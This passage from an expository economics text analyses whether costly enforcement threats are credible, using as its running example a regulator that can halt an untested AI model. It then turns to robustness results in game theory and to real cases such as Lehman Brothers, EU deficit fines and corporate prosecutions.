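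The threats in the customer case work differently because the enforcer keeps full control. Schelling warned that someone who says only that he *may* act admits that he still has a choice, which invites the other side to guess that he would rather not act. The firm in the customer case has no reason to guess this, because it knows that a halt will suit the enforcer half the time. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, described a closer match, which is to make a costly threat plausible by leaving the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do. A regulator could come closer to Schelling's version by referring every violation to a court whose verdict it could neither predict nor overrule.

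Schelling also pointed out that such a threat can stay credible after a violation goes unpunished. Surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safer. Likewise, a firm that escaped a halt in the customer case still faces a 50% chance of one the next time it breaks the rule. But firms that don't know the odds may take each unpunished violation as a sign that the enforcer is lenient, as they did in the models of reputation.

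### An uncertain threat of stricter standards

An enforcer can also create the uncertainty itself. In *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995) consider a government that wants stricter emission limits and a domestic firm that says it needs time to develop cleaner technology. In each period the government either imposes the limits, which ends the game, or delays. If it delays, the firm decides whether to pay for another attempt to develop the technology, and the attempt may fail. The government would most like to impose the limits on a firm that is ready, but it would rather impose them on an unprepared firm than leave things as they are.

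Suppose an attempt costs the firm 2.7 and succeeds half the time, success in the next period is worth 4, and early regulation would cost the firm 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected benefit of an attempt is 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8, which is less than it costs, so the firm wouldn't make one unprompted. A government that waited for the firm to be ready would wait forever. But by Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné's equations, a chance of about 2.4% per period that the government will impose the limits makes the firm willing to try.

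This threat is subgame perfect because the firm tries just often enough to make the government indifferent between regulating and waiting, so the government is willing to leave the choice to chance. The threat is also time-consistent, and Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné find that the two sides could not gain by renegotiating to another credible plan. The threat weakens as the firm makes progress. If the government cares more about the domestic industry, the firm tries less often, and Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné conclude that governments "are taken hostage" when they show such concern too openly.

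The result doesn't make the threat to halt credible in the original release example. The government in Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné's model prefers regulation to the status quo, so it would hold back only in the hope of something better. An enforcer that loses 2 by halting would not be indifferent, and even if it announced that it would decide by tossing a coin, it wouldn't want to halt when the toss required it.

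### How people respond to uncertain punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, Sousa (2010) tested whether people still cooperate when punishment may not take effect. He adapted Fehr and Gächter's experiment, in which members of a group contribute to a common project and can then pay to punish each other. His 96 participants played in fixed groups of four for ten periods. Each point of punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. In some groups every punishment took effect. In others, a ball drawn from a bingo cage each period decided whether the group's punishments took effect, with a probability of either 80% or 20%. If they didn't, nobody paid for them and the targets never learned of them.

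Contributions rose over time when punishment was certain to be enforced, and they rose almost as much when the chance of enforcement was 80%. Sousa found no significant difference between these two groups after the first period. When the chance was 20%, the typical contribution fell from the second period on, and in most later periods it was significantly lower than in the other groups. The low chance of enforcement didn't seem to discourage participants from trying to punish. In the middle periods, they seem to have assigned more punishment points to low contributors than participants in the other groups did.

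Sousa's model predicts a threshold like the one in the release example, equal to the gain from free riding divided by the penalty. The rules of the experiment suggest why 20% was too low. A member who kept all 20 tokens while the others contributed everything would end the first stage with 44 tokens, compared with 32 if he had contributed too. Punishment could take at most all 44, so at 20% he would lose no more than 8.8 on average, less than the 12 he gained. At 80%, a total of five points from the other three members would be enough to cancel the gain.

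Participants also contributed more if their group had seen more punishments take effect in earlier periods. Sousa concludes that "punishment needs to be exercised to be feared". That would be a problem for the enforcer in the customer case, since firms that comply never see a halt. Sousa tested only two uncertain levels, so the experiment doesn't show where between 20% and 80% the threat begins to work. He also reports that Walker and Halloran (2004) found no significant effect of uncertainty on contributions or punishment in a game played only once. In Sousa's experiment, a lottery decided whether punishment took effect, whereas in the customer case the firm has to predict the enforcer's choice.

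### The option to wait

The enforcer in the customer case learned the cost before it had to act. Often an enforcer can act sooner, but with less information. Suppose it finds out about the release immediately but needs another month to see how many customers depend on the model.

If the enforcer halts the model immediately, its expected payoff is -1.5. If it waits, it will halt the model only if doing so turns out to leave it 1 better off, which is worth 0.5 on average, but it also suffers whatever harm the model does during that month. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 minus that harm, so the enforcer waits unless the harm exceeds 2. It would do so even if it cared only about safety and fully intended to act in the end.

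Waiting weakens the threat because a late halt takes less away from the firm. The enforcer still halts half of all violations after a month, but by then the firm may have won its customers and published its results. If the month reduces the penalty from 10 to 7, the firm expects to gain 4 - 3.5 = 0.5 from violating, so it violates. With a 50% chance of a halt, the penalty has to stay above 8 to deter the firm.

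If the evidence is still unclear after a month, the enforcer may want to wait again, but a later halt can't prevent the harm done during the second month. Once more than 1 unit of that harm has occurred, even the cheaper kind of halt isn't worthwhile, and the enforcer lets the violation pass without ever having decided to be lenient. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when waiting became a failure to enforce.

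Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné mention a case in which a threat worked although the enforcer missed its own deadline. Klaus Töpfer, Germany's environment minister, threatened to make carmakers take back the 2 million cars that Germans scrapped each year, and Volkswagen and others rushed to set up systems for dismantling old cars. Töpfer had first given 1993 as the date for tougher rules, but the date passed without them.

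An enforcer has less reason to wait if it can easily reverse a halt. Suppose it can suspend the model for the month at a cost of 1, then decide whether to make the halt permanent. A suspension is worth 0.5 - 1 = -0.5 and prevents the harm during that month. The harm therefore has to exceed only 1, rather than 2, for suspending the model to be better than waiting.

### Commitment and flexibility

An enforcer that bound itself to halt every violation would have no reason to wait, but it would also have to order halts that turned out to be very expensive. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this trade-off in general terms, using a person who saves for the future. He knows that he will later be tempted to spend too much, but also that he may have a good reason to spend, such as an illness, which only he will be able to judge. He will give in to temptation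 if he keeps all his options, but he can't respond to the illness if he removes them all.

The dilemma arises because only the person knows whether he is ill. If an outsider could confirm the illness, the person could sign a contract that allowed extra spending only when he was ill. When nobody can confirm it, Amador and colleagues find that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, and for many distributions of the possible needs, that minimum is the whole plan. The person may save more than the minimum but not less, whatever need he claims, because beyond some point he would want to spend more than even the greatest possible need could justify. The minimum should be higher when the temptation to spend is stronger.

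An enforcer is tempted to be lenient after a violation, and only the enforcer knows what the halt would cost. Whether it should bind itself therefore depends on how well its later choices would deter firms if it didn't.

Suppose that in 10% of periods a firm violates the rule by accident, whatever the enforcer threatens. In the customer case, discretion already deters deliberate violations, so a strict rule that the enforcer must always apply adds no deterrence. After an accident, the enforcer loses 1.5 on average under the strict rule but gains 0.5 under discretion. This difference of 2 arises in 10% of periods, so the strict rule leaves the enforcer worse off by an average of 0.2 per period.

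In the discovery case, the enforcer should bind itself. With discretion, firms violate every period and the enforcer loses 4.8 each time. With a strict rule, only the accidents remain, and it loses 0.1 × (6 - 0.5) = 0.55 per period. A partial commitment would do slightly better. Discretion already produces a halt 30% of the time, and raising that by a little more than 10 percentage points is enough to deter firms. The enforcer could do this by binding itself to halt about one in seven of the violations it discovers late, and it would then lose about 0.49 per period.

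### Escape clauses

Rules often include an escape clause to handle this trade-off, a written condition under which the enforcer may decline to apply the rule. Suppose a halt leaves the enforcer 1 better off with probability 0.2, 1 worse off with probability 0.5, and 20 worse off with probability 0.3 because hospitals have come to depend on the model. An enforcer with discretion halts only when it gains from doing so, which is 20% of the time, so firms violate the rule. A strict rule deters them, but each accidental violation then leads to a halt that leaves the enforcer 6.3 worse off on average, almost entirely because of the hospitals.

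If the rule exempts models that hospitals depend on, the enforcer halts 70% of violations, which is more than enough to deter firms. The average net cost of its response to an accident falls from 6.3 to 0.3. With accidents in 10% of periods, the exemption lowers the average cost by 0.6 per period without encouraging deliberate violations. It could cover up to just under 60% of violations and firms would still comply.

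This works only if someone other than the enforcer can check whether hospitals depend on the model. If only the enforcer can tell, it will invoke the clause whenever a halt would leave it worse off, including the 50% of cases in which the loss is only 1. It then halts 20% of violations, as if it had no rule, so firms violate. A company safety policy would have the same weakness if it waived a halt whenever the company's own managers judged that a rival was about to overtake it.

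In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) study the best rule when an outsider can check the claim at a cost. In their model, a spender who is inclined to spend too much answers to a principal, who sets the rules and can order an audit. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the spender choose freely up to a limit. Beyond the limit, he can ask for an audit and gets the amount the audit justifies. These audits also deter spenders below the limit from exaggerating their needs, since they can't get more by doing so. But auditing every case is never best, however little audits cost.

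If audits are more expensive, the principal may do better with a more complicated rule, but only if it can commit to decisions it will later regret. Halac and Yared find that if it can't, a limit with an escape clause is best whenever audits are worthwhile at all. Under such a rule, a safety committee might be able to shorten a halt by a few days on its own authority but need an outside review to cancel it. In the hospital example, a review that cost 3 each time would add about 0.09 per period, much less than the 0.6 the clause saves.

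International trade rules have a similar form. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes rules that let governments set any tariff below an agreed cap but require them to verify their circumstances to exceed it. Halac and Yared give the example of Germany's limit on government borrowing. Until 2010, the government could exceed the limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe many situations. The later exception covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve its use and a plan to repay the extra debt.

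More precise conditions are easier to check but cover fewer situations. Halac and Yared note in another paper on fiscal rules that a constitution can't spell out what to do in every contingency. An enforcer with a narrow clause may therefore face an emergency that nobody thought to include.

If invoking the clause carries a penalty, nobody needs to check the enforcer's reasons. Suppose the enforcer loses 2 each time it invokes the clause, perhaps through a cut to its budget. It then orders a halt that would leave it only 1 worse off, but invokes the clause when a halt would harm hospitals and leave it 20 worse off. It again halts 70% of violations. The drawback is that it also takes the loss of 2 in genuine emergencies. Economists call such deliberate waste money burning. Amador and colleagues had concluded that money burning had no place in the best plan when a person could have only two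 levels of need, but *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, showed that it sometimes does.

Neither a price nor an outside check helps if the firm can create the emergency. A developer that knows about the exemption has a reason to sign up hospitals before anyone else. If it succeeds, the reviewers will confirm that hospitals depend on the model, the enforcer will truthfully invoke the clause, and the developer will keep its gain of 4.

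## Do the tests survive small doubts about payoffs?

In the customer and discovery cases, nobody knew in advance what a halt would cost, but everybody knew the odds. Subgame perfection similarly assumes, when it rejects the threat in the release example, that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. It also assumes that both players still believe this after something happens that neither expected.

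The last assumption is harder to defend than it looks. If an enforcer expected the firm to comply and then learns that it has released an untested model, the firm may have misjudged the enforcer. But the enforcer may also have misjudged the firm, in which case the enforcer may be wrong about what a halt would achieve.

### A small chance of a dangerous firm

Suppose that with a small probability e the firm is a dangerous type, which releases its model whatever the penalty. Most of the harm from such a release is still to come, so a halt, which still costs 3, averts harm of 8 instead of 1. Otherwise the firm is ordinary and has the payoffs of the release example. The firm knows its own type, but the enforcer doesn't.

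If ordinary firms comply, any violation must come from a dangerous firm. The enforcer then gains 5 by halting the model, so it does. An ordinary firm that violated the rule would be treated as dangerous and get -6, so it does better by complying. This is an equilibrium for every e above zero, even one in a billion, because the enforcer acts on the probability of danger after a violation, which is 1.

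The equilibrium passes all the tests described so far. Violations now happen with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines what the enforcer believes when it sees one, and each side would do strictly worse by changing its plan. But the same threat fails subgame perfection when e is exactly zero.

The outcome without enforcement also survives. If every firm violates, the enforcer learns nothing from a violation, and the probability of danger stays at e. A halt then averts 8e + (1 - e) = 1 + 7e units of harm on average, which is less than the 3 units the enforcer loses by halting as long as e is below 2/7, or about 29%. If one firm in 1,000 were dangerous and all 1,000 violated, halting every model would avert 1,007 units of harm, but the enforcer would lose 3,000.

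| Chance of a dangerous firm | Ordinary firms comply, enforcer halts violators | All firms violate, enforcer lets them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Rejected by subgame perfection | Passes |
| Above zero, below 2/7 | Passes | Passes |
| Above 2/7 | Passes | Not an equilibrium |

With a small doubt about payoffs, the tests therefore no longer rule out the threat, but they do not show that it is credible either. The outcome depends on what firms and enforcers expect of each other.

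The threat also depends on what share of violators are dangerous, even though dangerous firms themselves can be very rare. Suppose ordinary firms mean to comply but sometimes release an untested model by accident. The enforcer halts violators only if at least 2/7 of them are dangerous, so there can be at most 2.5 accidents for every dangerous release. If one firm in 1,000 is dangerous, the threat fails once more than about 2.5 ordinary firms in 1,000 have such an accident. If one in a million is dangerous, the limit is about 2.5 in a million, and few industries are that careful.

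### Doubts about the enforcer's tastes

The firm may instead be unsure about the enforcer, which is the strict type with probability p. The firm's violation gives no information about the enforcer's type, so p does not change, and a single firm still complies only if p is at least 0.4. If p is 0.001, the firm's expected payoff from violating the rule is 3.99 instead of 4.

In the reputation models, a much smaller chance that the enforcer is strict can deter a series of firms, but in a single round nothing adds to its effect. A tiny chance that the firm is dangerous has a larger effect, because the violation itself makes the enforcer certain of the danger. This requires the firm to know something that affects the enforcer's own payoff, such as how much harm a halt would avert. Developers often know more about this than their regulators, since they have watched their own models fail.

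### Which conclusions are safe?

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988) argue in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* that an analyst who can reject an equilibrium in one game, but not in games very close to it, has reason to reconsider rejecting it. Their analyst is certain about the rules of a finite game (who moves when and what they can see) but only nearly certain about the payoffs. In the nearby games, chance first picks one of several versions. The payoffs are almost certainly close to the original ones, but in unlikely versions they can be very different, though their size is limited.

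Fudenberg and colleagues then look for equilibria that are limits of strict equilibria in these nearby games. A strict equilibrium passes all the usual tests because every player would lose by switching to any strategy that could make a difference. They prove that if one player may know something about another's payoffs that the other doesn't, every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is a limit of this kind, and no other set of pure strategies is. The tests then rule out no Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

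In the proof by Fudenberg and colleagues, each player has a small chance of being "crazy", with one kind of craziness for each strategy he could follow. Sane players have payoffs that make them want to stick to the equilibrium plan if anyone else is crazy. After an unexpected move, they conclude that someone is crazy and carry out whatever the plan prescribes, including its threats. These preferences are strange, and Fudenberg and colleagues advise readers to consider carefully whether an analyst's doubts would extend that far.

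Fewer equilibria survive if each player knows its own payoffs and has no special information about anyone else's. An unexpected move then reveals something only about the player who made it. The threat in the release example fails again, because an enforcer that is sure to lose 2 by halting won't halt, whichever type of firm it faces. The equilibria that survive are, roughly, those that pass the trembling-hand test applied to the table of complete strategies. They include some that subgame perfection rejects. For example, a player who has departed from the plan once may be a type that will do so again, and the others may be right to act on that possibility.

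Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, ask what remains if players are rational but may hold mistaken expectations about each other. They too assume that players know their own payoffs and have small doubts about other people's. An analyst can then safely remove weakly dominated strategies once. After that, the analyst can remove only strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. A player who knows his own payoffs will avoid a weakly dominated strategy. But further rounds of removing such strategies require him to be certain that others have avoided theirs, and even a slight chance that they haven't can break a tie between two of his own strategies.

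| What players may doubt | Strategies an analyst can safely strike out | The threat in the release example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weakly dominated ones, in every round | Fails |
| Other players' payoffs | Weakly dominated ones once, then strictly dominated ones | Fails |
| Also whether others know more about their own payoffs than they do | Strictly dominated ones only | Survives |

In the release example, the enforcer's plan to enforce is weakly dominated, so we can strike it out. The firm then gets 0 from complying and 4 from violating, so complying is strictly dominated and we can strike it out too. Dekel and Fudenberg's rule allows both steps.

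It does not allow the steps we used earlier to remove the suspicious halt in the game where the enforcer could not see whether a model's flaw was minor or major. We first struck out releasing a model with a major flaw, and then struck out the plan to halt. The second step isn't safe, because halting and letting pass are equally good for the enforcer when the firm releases nothing. Suppose one firm in a million prefers to release a model with a major flaw and all the others stay out of the market. Every released model then has a major flaw, and the enforcer is right to halt it. A doubt about the firm's preferences is therefore enough to make the threat credible, even though the enforcer knows its own payoffs for every outcome.

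### What to think after a surprise

With a single firm, the enforcer moves last and has no later choices to predict. Surprises cause more trouble when the enforcer faces two firms in sequence. As in the chain-store paradox, backward induction predicts that both firms will violate the rule and that the enforcer will halt neither model.

Suppose that the enforcer does halt the first model, which the second firm had been sure no ordinary enforcer would do. The second firm could conclude that the enforcer must be strict, and comply. But backward induction requires it to predict that the enforcer will follow the theory next time, even though the enforcer has just departed from it.

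Ken Binmore and Philip Reny were among the theorists who objected to this in the 1980s. Dekel and Fudenberg, who cite both, call the problem an internal inconsistency, because the tests keep relying on a hypothesis about play "even after that hypothesis has been contradicted". Their own rule leaves the matter open. It eliminates the plan to halt the second model but keeps the second firm's plan to comply after seeing a halt, because that plan does no worse than violating if the first firm complies and no halt ever happens. The enforcer may therefore halt the first model in the hope that the second firm will comply, and the first firm may comply because it expects this.

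The enforcer and the second firm cannot both be right in this story. The second firm is impressed by a halt because it thinks ordinary enforcers don't halt models, but an ordinary enforcer halts one because it expects to impress the firm. Dekel and Fudenberg find the same mismatch in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds. Players may cooperate for a while if their expectations can differ, but in a Nash equilibrium they never cooperate, even if each is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs.

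Robert Aumann's *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995) defended backward induction by proving that it follows from common knowledge of rationality in games where players see all earlier moves and never value two outcomes equally. His demanding definition of rationality covers every decision players might face, including those that never arise. If players have this common knowledge at the start, nobody is ever surprised, so the theorem can leave open what the second firm should think after seeing a halt. Aumann's critics think that question is the one that matters, because the enforcer has to predict the second firm's reaction to decide whether to order the halt.

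Elchanan Ben-Porath later assumed less in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backwards Induction in Perfect-Information Games* (1997). His players are certain of each other's rationality at the start but may change their minds after a surprise. In games without ties, this leads to the same rule Dekel and Fudenberg found, which is to remove weakly dominated strategies once, then strictly dominated ones repeatedly. His result is compatible with Aumann's because the two theorems make different assumptions about what players continue to believe.

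A middle position is that a surprised player first looks for an explanation in which the other side is rational. The second firm can find one, since the enforcer may have halted the first model to make the second firm expect the same treatment. An enforcer with that motive will let the last violation pass, so the second firm violates. An enforcer that foresees this does not order the first halt, so the result is the same as under backward induction.

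This reasoning depends on the cost of the halt. With only one firm left to deter, an ordinary enforcer can gain at most 6 from its reputation. It might therefore bluff with a halt that has a net cost of 2, but not with one that has a net cost of 18, so the second firm would have to conclude from the more costly halt that the enforcer is strict. An ordinary enforcer could persuade the firm by ordering that halt, but it would lose at least 12 overall.

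### Doubts about what others believe

Players may also be unsure what others believe. Suppose two regulators must each decide whether to halt the same model, and the halt works only if both act. A joint halt is worth 0.4 to each, a regulator that acts alone loses 0.6, and doing nothing is worth 0. If these payoffs are common knowledge, it is an equilibrium for both regulators to act and also for neither to act.

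Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989 shows how fragile this is. In a version with these numbers, a joint halt is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or -0.4, and only regulator A learns which. Halting alone is always worth 1 less than halting together. If the value is 0.4, A's computer e-mails B's, B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

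If B hears nothing, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the value is -0.4, so it does nothing. If A has sent its first message and received no reply, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the message got lost and B is doing nothing. Halting the model is then worth at most 0.4/3 - 0.6 × 2/3, or about -0.27, so A does nothing either. The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive, so even after ten confirmations neither regulator acts, although both know that a joint halt is worthwhile and each knows that the other knows.

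If the alternative value had been 1.2 instead of -0.4, the same reasoning would have led both regulators to halt the model. In either case, a possibility that both have already ruled out determines what they do.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) generalised this example in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. They start with the rationalizable strategies, which are those left after repeatedly removing every strategy that isn't a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining strategies. They assume that there are finitely many players and actions, and that for every action, some conceivable payoffs would make it strictly best whatever the others did.

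Under these assumptions, Weinstein and Yildiz show that for any rationalizable action of a player in a model with finitely many types, there is a player with nearly the same beliefs for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. The second player's beliefs about payoffs, about others' beliefs, and so on can match the first's as closely as we like, up to any chosen level. An analyst who can check only a limited number of levels therefore cannot tell the two players apart. This means a prediction is robust only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, and the analyst can make such a prediction without a refinement.

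The theorem doesn't apply directly to the release example. If the firm complies, the plan to enforce makes no difference, so no payoffs could make it strictly best. Weinstein and Yildiz suggest adding small mistakes to get around this. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, summarises two 2012 papers that dealt with sequences of moves in other ways. In one of them, Yi-Chun Chen used the table of complete strategies and a weaker assumption about the possible payoffs, and reached similar results.

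In *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, Penta (2012) objected that Weinstein and Yildiz give players no information about payoffs, which is unnatural in many settings. Penta's players can have such information and must choose well at every decision they reach. Penta again found that a small change in beliefs can make any strategy that meets this weaker standard the only one that does, if the possible payoffs are varied enough. But if everyone knows for certain that a halt would leave the enforcer 2 worse off, the requirement to choose well already rules out the halt.

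Refinements do little to narrow the many outcomes of repeated games either. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz consider any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what he can secure for himself. They show that a slight change in the players' beliefs can make those payoffs the only rationalizable ones, even if the payoffs of the repeated game and the discount factor remain common knowledge.

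But beliefs that differ only slightly can have arisen in very different ways. In the e-mail game, the value that both regulators later ruled out had a 50% chance at the start. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that an analyst who knows the original odds, and cares only about situations that are likely to arise, can make sharper predictions. That doesn't resolve the example of the dangerous firm, because the doubt there is tiny from the start.

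### Contracts that depend on unused fines

Economists have used subgame perfection to design contracts as well as to judge threats. Suppose a good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. The buyer and seller both know which, but no court can verify it, and they want a contract that makes the buyer pay the true value. In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a method that uses fines that, in theory, nobody ever pays.

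In one version, the buyer announces the good's value and pays that price unless he announces 10 and the seller challenges him. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 10 and can then buy the good for 13. If he buys it, he presumably lied, and the seller receives both the 13 and his fine. If he refuses, the seller keeps the good, which is worth nothing to her, and must pay a fine of 10 to a third party, who also receives the buyer's fine.

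Backward induction gives the intended result. If a buyer who values the good at 14 lies, the seller challenges him because he would accept the offer at 13. She doesn't challenge a buyer who truthfully reports a value of 10, because he would refuse the offer. After the price and the fine, lying would leave the buyer who values the good at 14 with 14 - 13 - 10 = -9, so he tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

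Now suppose each side learns the value from a private signal that is rarely wrong, with both values equally likely beforehand. If buyers always report their signals truthfully, a seller whose signal was 14 and who hears "10" must conclude that the buyer's signal was 10. Even if the buyer learned the seller's signal, the two signals would cancel out, and he would value the good at 12 on average and refuse to pay 13. The seller would therefore lose by challenging him, so she doesn't. But then a buyer whose signal was 14 can also safely say "10", so truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium, however rare the errors are.

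Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors established this fragility in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation under Information Perturbations* (2012). They also proved that if any mechanism with several stages achieves a goal that no mechanism could achieve under the Nash condition alone, arbitrarily small errors in what the parties know can create a bad outcome that passes the sequential equilibrium test.

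Aghion, Ernst Fehr and two other economists later tested a Moore–Repullo mechanism in the laboratory. They reported in 2018 that a substantial number of buyers lied even when both sides knew the value exactly. Many buyers expected their partners to act irrationally and thought lying would be profitable. Buyers lied more often, and kept lying for longer, when there was a little uncertainty about the value.

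In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening reported that buyers whom the seller had rightly challenged often retaliated because the large fine angered them. In the contract above, a liar who has already paid his fine gains only 1 by accepting the offer at 13. Refusing costs him that 1 but costs the seller 33, because she gets -10 instead of 23. She gets 10 if she doesn't challenge, so she should challenge a lie only if she thinks the probability that the buyer will accept is above 20/33, or about 61%. If two liars in five refuse out of anger, challenges are no longer worthwhile. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening designed another mechanism that took such retaliation into account, and most participants told the truth under it.

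Experimenters can tell participants how much money each outcome pays, but this may not make the payoffs common knowledge. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine point out that this depends on how much people suspect each other of altruism or spite. The buyers' anger raised a large doubt of this kind. The experiments are therefore better evidence about ordinary resentment and mistrust than about the tiny errors in the 2012 theorem.

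### When the doubts can be named

The general theorems undermine the tests so severely because they allow almost any doubt about payoffs. An analyst who can say which doubts matter can build them into the game and then apply the tests. Penta (2013) argues in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that dropping all common knowledge about payoffs is often an unnecessarily demanding test of robustness.

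Wang relaxes one assumption at a time and finds that a specific doubt can sharpen a prediction. In one application, two players, A and B, choose at the same time but aren't sure whether one of them might see the other's choice before choosing. If everyone knows that A can't see B's choice first, but there is some chance that B will see A's, Wang finds that the strongest robust prediction is the outcome A would have chosen if he could have moved first in full view. The doubt therefore gives A much of the benefit of a commitment. Wang also shows that the middle position on surprises, in which players look for a rational explanation first, is robust to doubts about others' beliefs, but rules out nothing more once the possible payoffs are varied enough.

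In the example of the dangerous firm, the effect of the doubt depends on the share of violators for whom a halt would be worthwhile, which an enforcer can try to estimate. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 firms are dangerous and that 10 ordinary firms release untested models by accident. Halting all 12 would avert 26 units of harm, or about 2.2 per halt. Each halt costs the enforcer 3, so it would not carry out its threat. Now suppose the enforcer lets firms withdraw a model within a day without penalty, and 8 of the 10 careless firms do so. Of the 4 models still on the market, 2 are from dangerous firms, and a halt averts 4.5 units on average. The enforcer would now carry out its threat, although dangerous firms are no more common than before.

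## Do regulators carry out penalties that hurt them too?

Governments have often faced the same choice as the enforcer in the release example, with far more money at stake. The penalty may be letting a bank fail, fining a member state or convicting a company with tens of thousands of employees. Officials announced these penalties in calm times and later had to decide, sometimes over a weekend, whether to carry them out.

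### Refusing to rescue a bank

If a government never rescued banks, their owners and lenders would have good reason to watch the risks the banks take. But refusing a rescue is a penalty that hurts the government too, because one failing bank can bring down others.

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, an investment bank close to collapse. Critics called it a bailout. In September Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson let it be known that Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, would get no public money. No sale went through on those terms, and Lehman, which had more than $600 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

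The next day a money market fund that had lent to Lehman announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar, and investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds. That same day the government abandoned the threat it had carried out against Lehman, and the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for almost 80% of the company. On 3 October Congress approved a $700 billion rescue programme.

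Whether Lehman's collapse counts as enforcement is disputed. Paulson and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke later said that they had no legal power to save the bank because it lacked adequate collateral. The economist Laurence Ball examined Lehman's finances in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) and concluded that it had enough collateral, and that officials gave in to political pressure against bailouts and underestimated the damage. If Ball is right, they did carry out a threat that hurt them too, but they expected it to do less harm.

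The reforms that followed tried to make refusing a bailout less damaging, which in the release example would mean reducing the loss of 3 from a halt. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 stopped the Fed from lending to a single failing company and gave regulators a procedure for winding up a large one at the expense of its shareholders and creditors. Under rules that the EU adopted in 2014, owners and lenders must normally absorb losses of at least 8% of a bank's liabilities before it can draw on a rescue fund.

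When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, more than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. US law required the deposit insurer to choose the method cheapest for its fund, which would have meant losses for large depositors. But the law allowed an exception for risks to the whole financial system, which the Treasury Secretary could invoke with the support of the Fed and the insurer. They used it within two days to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. Shareholders lost their investment and senior managers lost their jobs. The insurer put the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at about $16 billion and recovered it from other banks.

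A week later, the Swiss authorities set aside their plan for winding up Credit Suisse and arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later judged that the plan could have worked.

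Regulators in 2023 therefore imposed the part of the penalty that fell on a few people and withheld the part whose harm might have spread. This could still discourage a bank's owners from taking risks, but it gives large depositors little reason to check whether their bank is safe.

### Fining a government for its deficit

EU countries have agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, and those that use the euro can be fined if they don't. France and Germany broke the limit in the early 2000s. In November 2003 the member states' finance ministers, who might need leniency from each other, declined to move the two countries further through the procedure that can lead to fines.

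In 2011 the EU changed its voting rules so that a fine proposed by its executive, the European Commission, would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against it. The first serious test came in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which had been about 5.1% and 4.4% of GDP in 2015. Each country could be fined up to 0.2% of its GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain.

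A fine would have added to the deficits it was meant to punish. It would also have come a month after Britain voted to leave the EU, while Spain had only a caretaker government. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers agreed. The new voting rule had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but it still let the Commission propose no fine.

Both countries got their deficits below 3% within a few years, helped by economic growth, so leniency does not seem to have encouraged them to overspend more. We can't tell what other governments learned from it. The EU has fined countries for a lesser offence. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because officials in the region of Valencia had misreported their spending. But by 2024, when the EU rewrote its rules, it had never fined a country for an excessive deficit. The new rules replaced the fine of 0.2% of GDP with instalments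 of up to 0.05% every six months, which should be easier to impose.

### Convicting a company

In 2002 US prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. A jury convicted the firm, and it stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

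Prosecutors then made more use of agreements in which a company admits the facts, pays a penalty and accepts supervision, and the government drops the charge if the company complies. HSBC signed one in December 2012 and paid $1.9 billion, after Mexican drug cartels laundered money through the bank. According to *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of a congressional committee, senior Justice Department officials overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge HSBC, and British authorities warned of the consequences for financial markets. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a charge might hurt the economy.

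The fear that a conviction will destroy a company may have been exaggerated. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the lawyer Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. However, prosecutors chose which companies to charge and may have avoided the fragile ones.

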